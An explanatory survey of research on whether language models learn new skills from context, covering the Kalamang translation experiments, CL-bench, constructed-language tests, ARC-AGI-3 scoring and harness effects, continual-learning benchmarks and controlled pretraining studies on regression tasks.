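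The same experiment on two better-known languages shows why the no-context control matters. Gemini scored 42.6 translating into Nepali with a Nepali grammar in the prompt and 42.5 without it, so the grammar made almost no difference. Without the control, Nepali would have looked like the greatest success at learning from a book, because 42.6 is well above the 34.4 that Gemini reached into Kalamang with the Kalamang book. For Guarani, a language of Paraguay, the book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, while its example sentences alone gave 25.8.

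Translation may be the wrong task for a grammar book, which linguists write for other linguists. Aycock and colleagues therefore asked Gemini to label the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and grammatical roles. Gemini's accuracy was 40.1% with the whole book, 45.4% with only the example sentences and 21.0% with only the explanations. It was highest, at 46.1%, with the examples plus a structured summary of features such as word order. The researchers take this as evidence that models can use grammatical information when it is in a suitable form. But the test contained only 447 words, so the 0.7-point lead over the examples alone amounts to a handful of correct labels. The same summary also improved Gemini's ability to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones by up to 3%.

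Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and a stronger model may well benefit more from the explanations. Aycock and colleagues published their data, including the divided grammar, so newer models may have been trained on Kalamang. Anyone who repeats the test will therefore also need a new score without the book.

### Five hundred invented or obscure contexts

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench, a benchmark that covers more than language learning. It has 500 contexts, which are documents or sets of data averaging about 10,000 tokens, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some contexts, altered real material for others, and drew the rest from obscure or very recent sources.

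In one task, the model is given the manual for an imaginary drone-delivery system. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that doesn't exist. The model has to refuse and write a safe alternative using only commands from the manual. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused, but it failed the task because its alternative left out the required request for airspace and didn't name the drone or the destination.

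Each task has a list of criteria, 16.6 on average, and a model solves the task only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. People who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with more than 90% of them, but grading errors could still matter when scores are low. The original study, published in February 2026, tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 itself did best, solving 23.7%. The table shows GPT-5.1's results by type of context.

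| The context contains | For example | Contexts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The laws and precedents of a fictional country | 190 | 25.3% |
| A system of rules | A new programming language | 140 | 23.7% |
| A procedure | A product manual | 100 | 23.8% |
| Data or a simulation | Measurements that follow an unstated law | 70 | 18.1% |

Later results are somewhat higher. In *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026), models set themselves practice tasks on each context and wrote down the rules they had missed. Adding these notes to the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and the older GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. In June, the tracking site LLM Stats listed a developer-reported score of 20.5% for MiniMax M3. A method from July brought GPT-5.1 to 28.1%. GPT-5.1's score without such help varies from 21.1% to 23.7% between the studies,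 partly because their settings differed, so gains are comparable only within a study. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

As a control, Dou and colleagues removed the context from a random sample of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. The researchers conclude that almost none of the tasks can be solved without learning from the context.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes this control weaker than it looks. If a model without the context met each criterion 70% of the time, and the criteria were independent, it would meet all 17 criteria on a typical task only 0.2% of the time (0.7<sup>17</sup>). So a model could score close to zero even if it already knew most of what an answer needs. Counting how many criteria the model meets with and without the context would show how much the context adds.

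Dou and colleagues also report no human score. They explain that the experts who wrote the contexts would be biased and that other people might lack the background to understand them. Without a human score, we can't tell whether a score of 23.7% means that models learn badly from such documents or that the tasks are very demanding.

### Learning a skill or following a specification

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (July 2026) sorted 31,592 of the benchmark's criteria. They distinguish what an answer says from the local rules about how it must be given, which they call specifications. In their example, a model has to read a stream of numbered events and log anything unusual. Noticing that a number is missing counts as content, while writing the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning", as a long manual requires, counts as specification.

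They assigned a criterion to one of the two groups only if GPT-5.1 and a fixed set of rules agreed on it. By this standard, 55.4% of the criteria test specifications, 22.6% test content and 22.0% are unclear. Three people with PhD-level training checked a sample of 300 and agreed with more than 90% of the clear classifications.

The many rules about form rarely reflect the graders' private preferences. Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specification criteria, or about 53% of all criteria, to the task or its context. Most are stated explicitly there, and others appear as described checks, examples or repeated patterns. Only 0.4% had no basis in the context. But a model could infer fewer than a quarter of these criteria from the user's question alone, so it has to notice rules that seem barely related to the question and are scattered through a long text.

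The analysis also shows that the low scores partly reflect near misses. GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the individual criteria. It missed 281 tasks by a single criterion, which was a specification in three quarters of those cases. If it had met the missing criterion in all 281, its score would have risen to about 37%.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether drawing the model's attention to the specifications would help. In their method, the model lists the rules that the context imposes on the answer, writes a draft, checks it against the list and repairs any violations. This raised GPT-5.1 to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists from other tasks pushed the score below its starting point, and the same amount of general self-criticism did not improve it. The improvement therefore came from the rules of the particular context. Twelve other methods, many of which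 search the context for relevant passages, raised the score by less than one point or lowered it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, describes CL-bench as a measure of learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts. The results support the claim that models aren't just recalling facts reasonably well. Whether they show learning depends on what the model is supposed to have learned. A model that prints a flag because of an instruction on page 30 has picked up a new fact, but it could already follow written instructions. Dou and colleagues similarly say that their own benchmark provides new knowledge while the model supplies the reasoning. Success on most tasks is therefore evidence that the model can combine new information with skills it already had.

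The 70 contexts with data or simulations are the strongest candidates for more than that, because the model has to work out a pattern that nobody has stated. Even here, the skill is often old. One context lists the positions of an electron as it spirals through a magnetic field, and the task is to find the angle at which it entered. No model could answer without the data, but the method is standard physics. GPT-5.2 found the right angle and still failed, because it did not explain the direction it had assumed for the field or give the units of the position variables. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model could not extract the answer from the data.

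To separate the two abilities, a tester could give one score for content and another for following the specifications. The tester could also state all the rules about form next to the question, so that following them no longer depends on careful reading. Any remaining failures would then be better evidence about what the model had learned from the material.

### Languages that nobody has spoken

Constructed languages give the tester full control over the rules. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues used them to test a strong version of the well-known criticism that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described odd languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules that conflict with ordinary text. A model that relied only on familiar word patterns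 should do badly on this test.

The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. All except Llama 3 had been further trained to follow instructions. Qwen3 was tested both with and without writing out its reasoning before answering. Each model produced 50 outputs for every rule.

A model may repeat strange letter combinations simply because it has just read them in the prompt, and a no-context control would miss this. In one group of prompts, the researchers therefore asked for three kinds of story. The first prompt asked for a story in ordinary English. The second listed rare pairs of letters but still asked for ordinary English. The third gave the same list, described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in each kind of story, after the researchers had removed surrounding text such as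 comments.

| Model | English story | Pairs listed, English story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect and being told to use them had a very large one, so echoing can't explain the result. Llama 3 was the exception. Its stories in the "new language" contained almost no rare pairs, and not reliably more than when the prompt only listed the pairs.

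In another pair of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. In the harder version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that occur close together usually have related meanings. All the models chose less similar verbs when the prompt asked for unrelated ones, but they also marked fewer verbs correctly.

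The hardest tasks were translations with a single answer key. The first has about 15 rules, covering vocabulary, word order and tense. The ending *-qw* marks the past in one of its two invented systems and the future in the other, so copying the endings gives the wrong tense. The second has about 17 rules, and its answer is made up of digits and punctuation marks, none of which appear in the prompt. Every model came closer to the key than random strings did on the first task. On the second, typical similarity to the key, from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched a key exactly.

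Exact matches on such long lists of rules are strong evidence that these models do more than reproduce surface patterns, but weaker evidence that they learned something new. Each rule in the prompt explicitly describes a familiar operation, such as replacing a word, adding an ending or changing the order. Carrying out 17 of these at once is recombination. The drop from the first translation task to the second fits that reading, since errors should increase as more parts are combined.

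Zimmerman and colleagues also looked for signs that the tasks had been in the training data. They searched eight large public collections of training text for 19 distinctive phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in passages unrelated to the tasks. The search included OLMo's training data, so the result is most informative for that model. But OLMo failed the hardest task, and Qwen3, which did best on it, was trained on data that outsiders cannot search.

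The researchers state other limits. They looked only at outputs, so they can't say how the models represent the rules, or whether a model that failed had missed a rule or only had trouble producing the right symbols. They claim that some abstraction occurs, but not that the models reason or understand as people do. The story prompts differ in more than the instruction to use the letter pairs, and a copying error left the middle condition with less varied wording than they had planned. Five model set-ups are too few to show which features of a model matter.

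### New items and new kinds of task

Keeping test questions secret is not enough to show whether a model learned a skill from the prompt or recalled it from training. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) describe a system in which language models write a new benchmark from a short task description, answer it and grade one another. They compared 400 of the generated items with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no shared 13-word sequence. They say this supports their claim that the generated items cannot have appeared in any model's training.

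The comparison covered only 491 benchmark items, whereas a training corpus contains trillions of tokens. It would also miss semantic duplicates, which are a particular risk because the models that write the items were trained on much the same web text as the models that answer them. And the items involve summarising, answering questions, writing code and reasoning, all of which models are trained heavily on.

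Another experiment by Apartsin and Aperstein shows how much this last point can matter. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, until it had memorised 200 public science questions, then tested it on 100 questions of the same kind it had not seen.

| Model | The 200 public questions | 100 unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before the extra training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after it | 100% | 74% |
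| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model appeared to beat GPT-4o mini on the public questions. The unseen questions ranked the two correctly, with GPT-4o mini ahead, which is the point Apartsin and Aperstein want to make. But the small model also gained 21 points on the unseen questions, because it had practised on 200 similar ones. Fresh questions therefore remove the benefit of memorising answers, but a model can still benefit from practising on similar questions.

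Invented content has the same weakness. One rough check is to describe a task in a single sentence without its invented names. A dispute in a fictional country becomes "apply written rules to the facts of a case", and the Kalamang test becomes "translate with the help of examples". If people already teach and practise what the sentence describes, the test only puts new items into a familiar kind of task. The sentence is harder to write when each puzzle has its own unstated rule, as in ARC-AGI, but the puzzles can still share a format that models have practised.

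Testers can also measure how much novelty matters by writing matching questions about real statutes that the model probably knows and invented ones of the same length and difficulty. They could then ask both sets of questions with and without the statutes in the prompt. If the model does equally well on both sets with the text, but fails the invented set without it, it has taken the new rules from the prompt and applied them with a skill it already had.

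## Measuring how fast models learn unfamiliar games

Tests with invented rules usually record whether a model gives the right answer, but not how much it had to see first. Two people may play a new card game equally well after a week, even if one understood it after two rounds and the other after two hundred. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed judging AI systems by how quickly they learn. The ARC-AGI tests grew out of his paper. Scores on the newest of them, a set of video games without instructions, rose from below 1% to 100% in 2026.

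### Why learning speed is harder to buy than skill

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by building knowledge of the task into a system or giving it more training data. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle a task they had not prepared for. We can assume that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. A chess program may instead play well because its developers built in knowledge of chess or gave it enough training data.

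He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors (the knowledge it starts with) and experience into skill across a range of tasks, allowing for how hard it is to generalise in each. If two systems have the same priors and get the same practice on tasks not announced in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. More training data may still raise a system's skill, but it also counts as experience, so it no longer raises the system's measured intelligence.

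Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. Testers don't need to settle that dispute to find out whether a model learned something during a test.

The difficulty is that nobody can measure a language model's priors and experience. Chollet worked around this by building tasks that need only what people know from infancy: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to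 *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Chollet wrote that a test of learning speed should not be used on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Language models do not meet this condition, because their trillions of tokens of training data describe thousands of puzzles and games. A model's speed on a new one may partly reflect that training.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move, which may be a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. The player isn't told what the moves do or how to win. In a game called ls20, for example, the player has to discover that a symbol must change several times to match another object on the map.

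The screens contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike each other. As a rough check, they treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

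The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics differ from those of the public ones. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the semi-private games to the company that runs it, and it acknowledges a small risk that they leak.

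The foundation measured human performance by paying members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 participants, who had one attempt at each game they played. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. A typical player does much worse. On the public games, which are easier, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

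### Counting actions

A player makes some moves to learn how a game works and others to carry out a plan. The score counts both, so blind trial and error scores poorly even if it eventually succeeds. The winner of a trial competition described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions, because it relied largely on trial and error. The score doesn't count reasoning between moves, so it measures how much experience of the game a system needs, regardless of how much computing it uses.

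Let *a* be the number of actions the AI took on a level and *h* the human baseline, which is the median for people who completed that level. The basic score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

In the technical report's example, the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, so the AI scores (10/100)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01, or 1%. With 20 actions, it would have scored 25%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus, which can make up for slower play on another level of the same game.

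Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, divided by 15. An AI that matched the baseline on three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and never finished the fifth would score

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%

The final score is the average over all games. The maximum is 100%, which requires at least matching the median successful player throughout. This standard is demanding because the baseline excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

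### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which here passes each screen to the model, carries out its moves and determines what it can still see of its earlier play. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's memory features to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise old material when the history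 grows too long.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness scores for three more models, which the table combines with the foundation's own figures.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory matters this much because a model with fixed weights can keep what it learns about the rules only in its prompt. When a harness deletes part of the record, the model loses some of what it learned.

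OpenAI found two such losses when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 past screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

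GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings support the same conclusion. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and 35.2% with the standard harness. With a little reasoning, its score with the standard harness fell to 17.5%. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the standard harness preserves. If so, the standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes.

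The foundation now publishes both scores. It told The Decoder in July that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

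That is the right comparison for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter better tests whether a model can learn during play because it deletes less of what the model has learned.

With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, the median successful player, on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won. The action counts are more informative than the score of 99.9%, which would be almost the same if Astra had only just matched the baseline.

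### Learning during play or practice beforehand

Results on the hidden games suggest that the model learned during play. It had to know what each move does and what counts as winning, and if the games stayed hidden, it could not have learned this from training text. It also took too few actions to have relied on blind search. A leak can't be ruled out entirely, because earlier OpenAI models had already played the semi-private games, but the published results show no sign of one.

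Astra's notes also record rules and plans. One entry, "rotate=(49,18)", stores the position of a rotation control. Another lists, in order, the changes to make to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate run where it could write code, Astra built a maze solver for the game tu93, added the rules of combat, then modelled patrolling guards and checked its predictions against what happened.

These examples all come from public games, though. The foundation had released human replays of them in April, along with a program that wins all of them by repeating human moves. A model released in September may have trained on such material. The notes show that Astra writes down rules in a usable form, but only the hidden games show that it doesn't need to have seen the rules before.

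Earlier models failed in ways that help interpret Astra's success. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and found that both models kept mistaking new games for ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. These errors in task recognition led them to waste moves testing rules that did not apply. Opus 4.7 also completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, then failed the next level, where that misunderstanding mattered. A single win is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the rules, whereas completing nearly every level in few actions, as Astra did, is much better evidence.

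The alternative explanation is that Astra had practised on similar games. Training on thousands of them could teach a model to try each key once, look for the object it controls and write down what changed. It could also teach common mechanics such as pushing, matching and mirroring. The model would still have to find out which mechanics a new game used, but it would be choosing among ones it already knew.

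The foundation believes something similar happened with its older grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. By then, few hidden puzzles will differ much from those in training. The technical report's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. The foundation concludes that ARC-AGI data was well represented in training, though it can't tell whether developers deliberately targeted the test.

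Some current scores fit that account. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on the second version of the grid puzzles and 2.6% on the games. If it were simply good at inferring new rules, one might expect a smaller gap. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol's low score depended heavily on its harness.

To discourage targeted preparation, the foundation leaves scores from the public games off its official leaderboard. It also excludes systems built or trained specifically for ARC-AGI-3. But it can only exclude systems whose special preparation it knows about, and its post on Astra does not discuss which games OpenAI used in training.

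Preparation can achieve a great deal without any change to a model's weights. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the record of play and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. (Games on which it first scored below 80% got another run at a higher reasoning setting, and the better result counted.)

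Such preparation can carry over to games that the designers have not seen. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. The competition's games are hidden, but entrants build their systems for this type of game, so a high score doesn't require a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. The systems must still discover the rules of each game as they play.

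Independent commentators disagree about how much OpenAI's figures show. TNW reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Both comments concern OpenAI's launch figures in general. For ARC-AGI-3, picking the best reasoning setting makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where the six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, but with the standard harness the range is 17.5% to 62.7%.

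TNW also reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on a general index of model ability from the firm Artificial Analysis. Targeted training would produce this combination of a huge gain on games and none on a broad index. But this is weak evidence, because a broad index may be a poor measure of how fast a model learns.

Whether practice on similar games would count against Astra depends on what the practice taught. Chollet separates knowledge about the world, which a test should control for, from strategies for learning, which he considers part of intelligence. Knowing that puzzle games often contain mirrored movement is knowledge about the world, while a habit of testing one key at a time is a learning strategy. Chollet admits that the boundary is fluid. Training on games would probably teach both.

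The results are strong evidence that Astra works out the rules of a new game as it plays, and does so in fewer moves than most successful players. They don't show that it would learn equally fast in a setting unlike a puzzle game. The foundation says that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format, with deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

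### Measuring what experience adds

ARC-AGI-3 has no equivalent of the no-context control, a run in which the model plays without what it has learned so far. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is built around comparing a system's performance with and without what it has learned. This benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, the collection of invented and obscure documents. A system works through a series of related problems in one of six fields, including software engineering, poker and disease forecasting. The problems share a hidden structure that the system can discover only by working on them.

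In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names such as "g2_reviews", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

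They run each system twice. In the stateful run it keeps its experience of earlier problems, and in the stateless run it meets every problem afresh. The gain on a problem is the difference between the two rewards. To compare different fields, the researchers divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose a system uses nine queries per question when it starts afresh and three when it remembers. Measured against a baseline of 15 queries, it saves 40% in the first case and 80% in the second. If the maximum reward is 1, the normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 67%. A system that already knew everything it needed from training would do equally well in both runs, so its gain would be zero even if its score were high.

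The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, had a normalised gain of 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than special memory systems. But GPT-5.4 gained about as much with Mem0, which stores and retrieves selected facts, as with the full history (20.2% and 20.1%). It gained only 7.8% when it kept its own notepad. *MemoryBench* (2025), which tests learning from simulated user feedback, also found existing memory systems far from perfect.

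A system can also show a large gain because it started poorly. With a notepad, Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2%, yet its final reward was barely above what GPT-5.4 achieved with no experience. In the database series, the top-ranked system's reward often fell to zero in the stateless run, so much of its gain there came from avoiding failures. The rewards with and without experience are therefore worth reporting alongside the gain.

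The comparison also does not remove everything that training contributes. Knowing how to write a database query helps in both runs, so it cancels out. But a trained habit of recording table names for later helps only when the system can remember them, so it increases the gain. The measure shows that the system used its recent experience, but not where it learned to use experience well.

All of the models in the study came out before GPT-6. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, so its modest gain here does not show how newer models would do. Similar tests continue to appear. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) applies the idea to professional work and describes several others, including SkillFlow, in which agents start with no stored skills and build them up over families of related tasks.

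The same comparison could help settle the dispute over the games. A tester could have one copy of a model play a hidden game from the first level and a fresh copy start on the last level, then compare how many actions each needs to finish the last level. If both need about the same number, the earlier levels taught the first copy little that it did not already know from training or could not quickly work out on the last level.

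## Training models on data that is known

The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra had practised on similar games would be easy to settle if outsiders knew what it had trained on. Researchers who train a model themselves know what data it was trained on, and can then test what it learns from a prompt. These models tend to be small, because few research groups can afford to train a large one and data with reliable records of where it came from is scarce.

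### A fixed number of regression tasks

The cleanest experiments leave out language altogether. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on nothing but linear regression. In their basic set-up, each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each input *x* is also a list of eight numbers, and its answer is

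*y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub> + noise

A prompt contains up to 16 inputs from one task. The model predicts the answer to each input given the earlier inputs and their answers.

The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random from a bell curve centred on zero, then trained the model on 128 million prompts built from those tasks, with fresh inputs and noise in each prompt. A task drawn afterwards from the same bell curve is certain to be new to the model.

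Raventós and colleagues compared the trained models with two mathematical predictors. The first knows only the training tasks. It gives each one a weight according to how well it fits the examples in the prompt, then averages their coefficients:

weight of task *i* ∝ exp(−Σ (*y* − *w<sub>i</sub>* · *x*)<sup>2</sup> / 2σ<sup>2</sup>)

Here σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the noise, and the sum runs over the examples. This is the Bayesian account of in-context learning, with a finite list of candidates. The second predictor is ridge regression, which knows nothing about the particular training tasks, only that coefficients come from the bell curve. It fits the examples directly while pulling its estimate slightly towards zero. With a single coefficient, its estimate is

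*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>)

Suppose that there is one coefficient, that training included only the values −1 and 1, and that the prompt comes from a new task with the value 0.5. For simplicity, every example has an input of 1 and an answer of exactly 0.5. With σ<sup>2</sup> = 0.25, as in the study, the two predictors give these estimates:

| Examples in the prompt | Knows only the training tasks | Ridge regression |
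|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

As evidence accumulates, the first predictor assigns more probability to the wrong answer, 1, because it is the closest value on its list, while ridge regression approaches the right answer.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, which is the best possible method for new tasks. With enough of them, the transformers solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

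To find where the change happens, the researchers kept the tasks the same and trained on more prompts. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, longer training made the models more specialised in those tasks, as one would expect. Above it, longer training made the models more like ridge regression, even though the first predictor would have scored better on the training data.

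Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformers could handle new tasks only because they stored the 30,000 training tasks imprecisely, so that a blurred memory covered the gaps between them. They blurred the first predictor's list of tasks by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, and the transformers still did better. The researchers conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

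Above the threshold, the models were not choosing from a stored list of tasks. But every training prompt was a linear regression problem, so the models learned the method in training and only the coefficients from the prompt.

The threshold also depended on the model and the problem. For a smaller network, it fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because the network had less room to memorise them. When the researchers used a larger network and doubled the number of coefficients to 16 and then to 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, although the range of possible tasks grows far faster.

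The total amount of training data did not determine which side of the threshold a model fell on. Below the threshold, more data without more tasks made the models worse at new tasks. So training on the trillions of tokens in a modern corpus is not enough to show that a model can learn new tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide such a corpus into tasks and count them.

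### Outside the training mixture

All the new tasks in that study belonged to the family the models had trained on. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) examined tasks that fell between the training families or outside them. Its main network had 9.5 million weights.

One training mixture combined dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients matter, with sparse ones, in which only two do. The network had to infer from the prompt which kind it was given. With 16 examples, it did about as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone, so having to recognize the task barely reduced its accuracy. A network trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones.

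Another training mixture contained both straight lines and waves. The network predicted each well, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together. They were reasonable only when either the line or the wave made up most of the sum.

The researchers also varied the frequency of the waves. In training, the average frequency was 1, and fewer than one wave in ten million had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01. The network handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on waves far outside the usual range.

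The two studies are consistent if a network can learn a method for a family of functions by training on varied examples from it, but does not learn to add functions from two families by training on each family separately. Raventós and colleagues also found that networks above the threshold solved tasks halfway between two training tasks. But a function halfway between two linear functions is also linear, whereas the sum of a line and a wave belongs to neither family.

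Language models do recombine skills, as Gemma-2 did when it learned off-by-one addition. Ordinary text is full of combinations of skills, so training on it may teach a model to combine skills as well as to use each one. The experiments with numbers can't test this explanation. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to turn their numbers into tokens and train a model more like a language model, but could not get it to learn well.

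Controlled data can also show when accurate predictions rest on the wrong rule. Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?", 2026) describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. The researchers knew this because they had written the true law into the simulation.

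### A language model from 1930

Controlling the training data is much harder with language, but most text has a date. A vintage model is trained only on text from before a chosen year, so in principle its training data contains nothing about later inventions, and any of these can serve as a new task.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computing.

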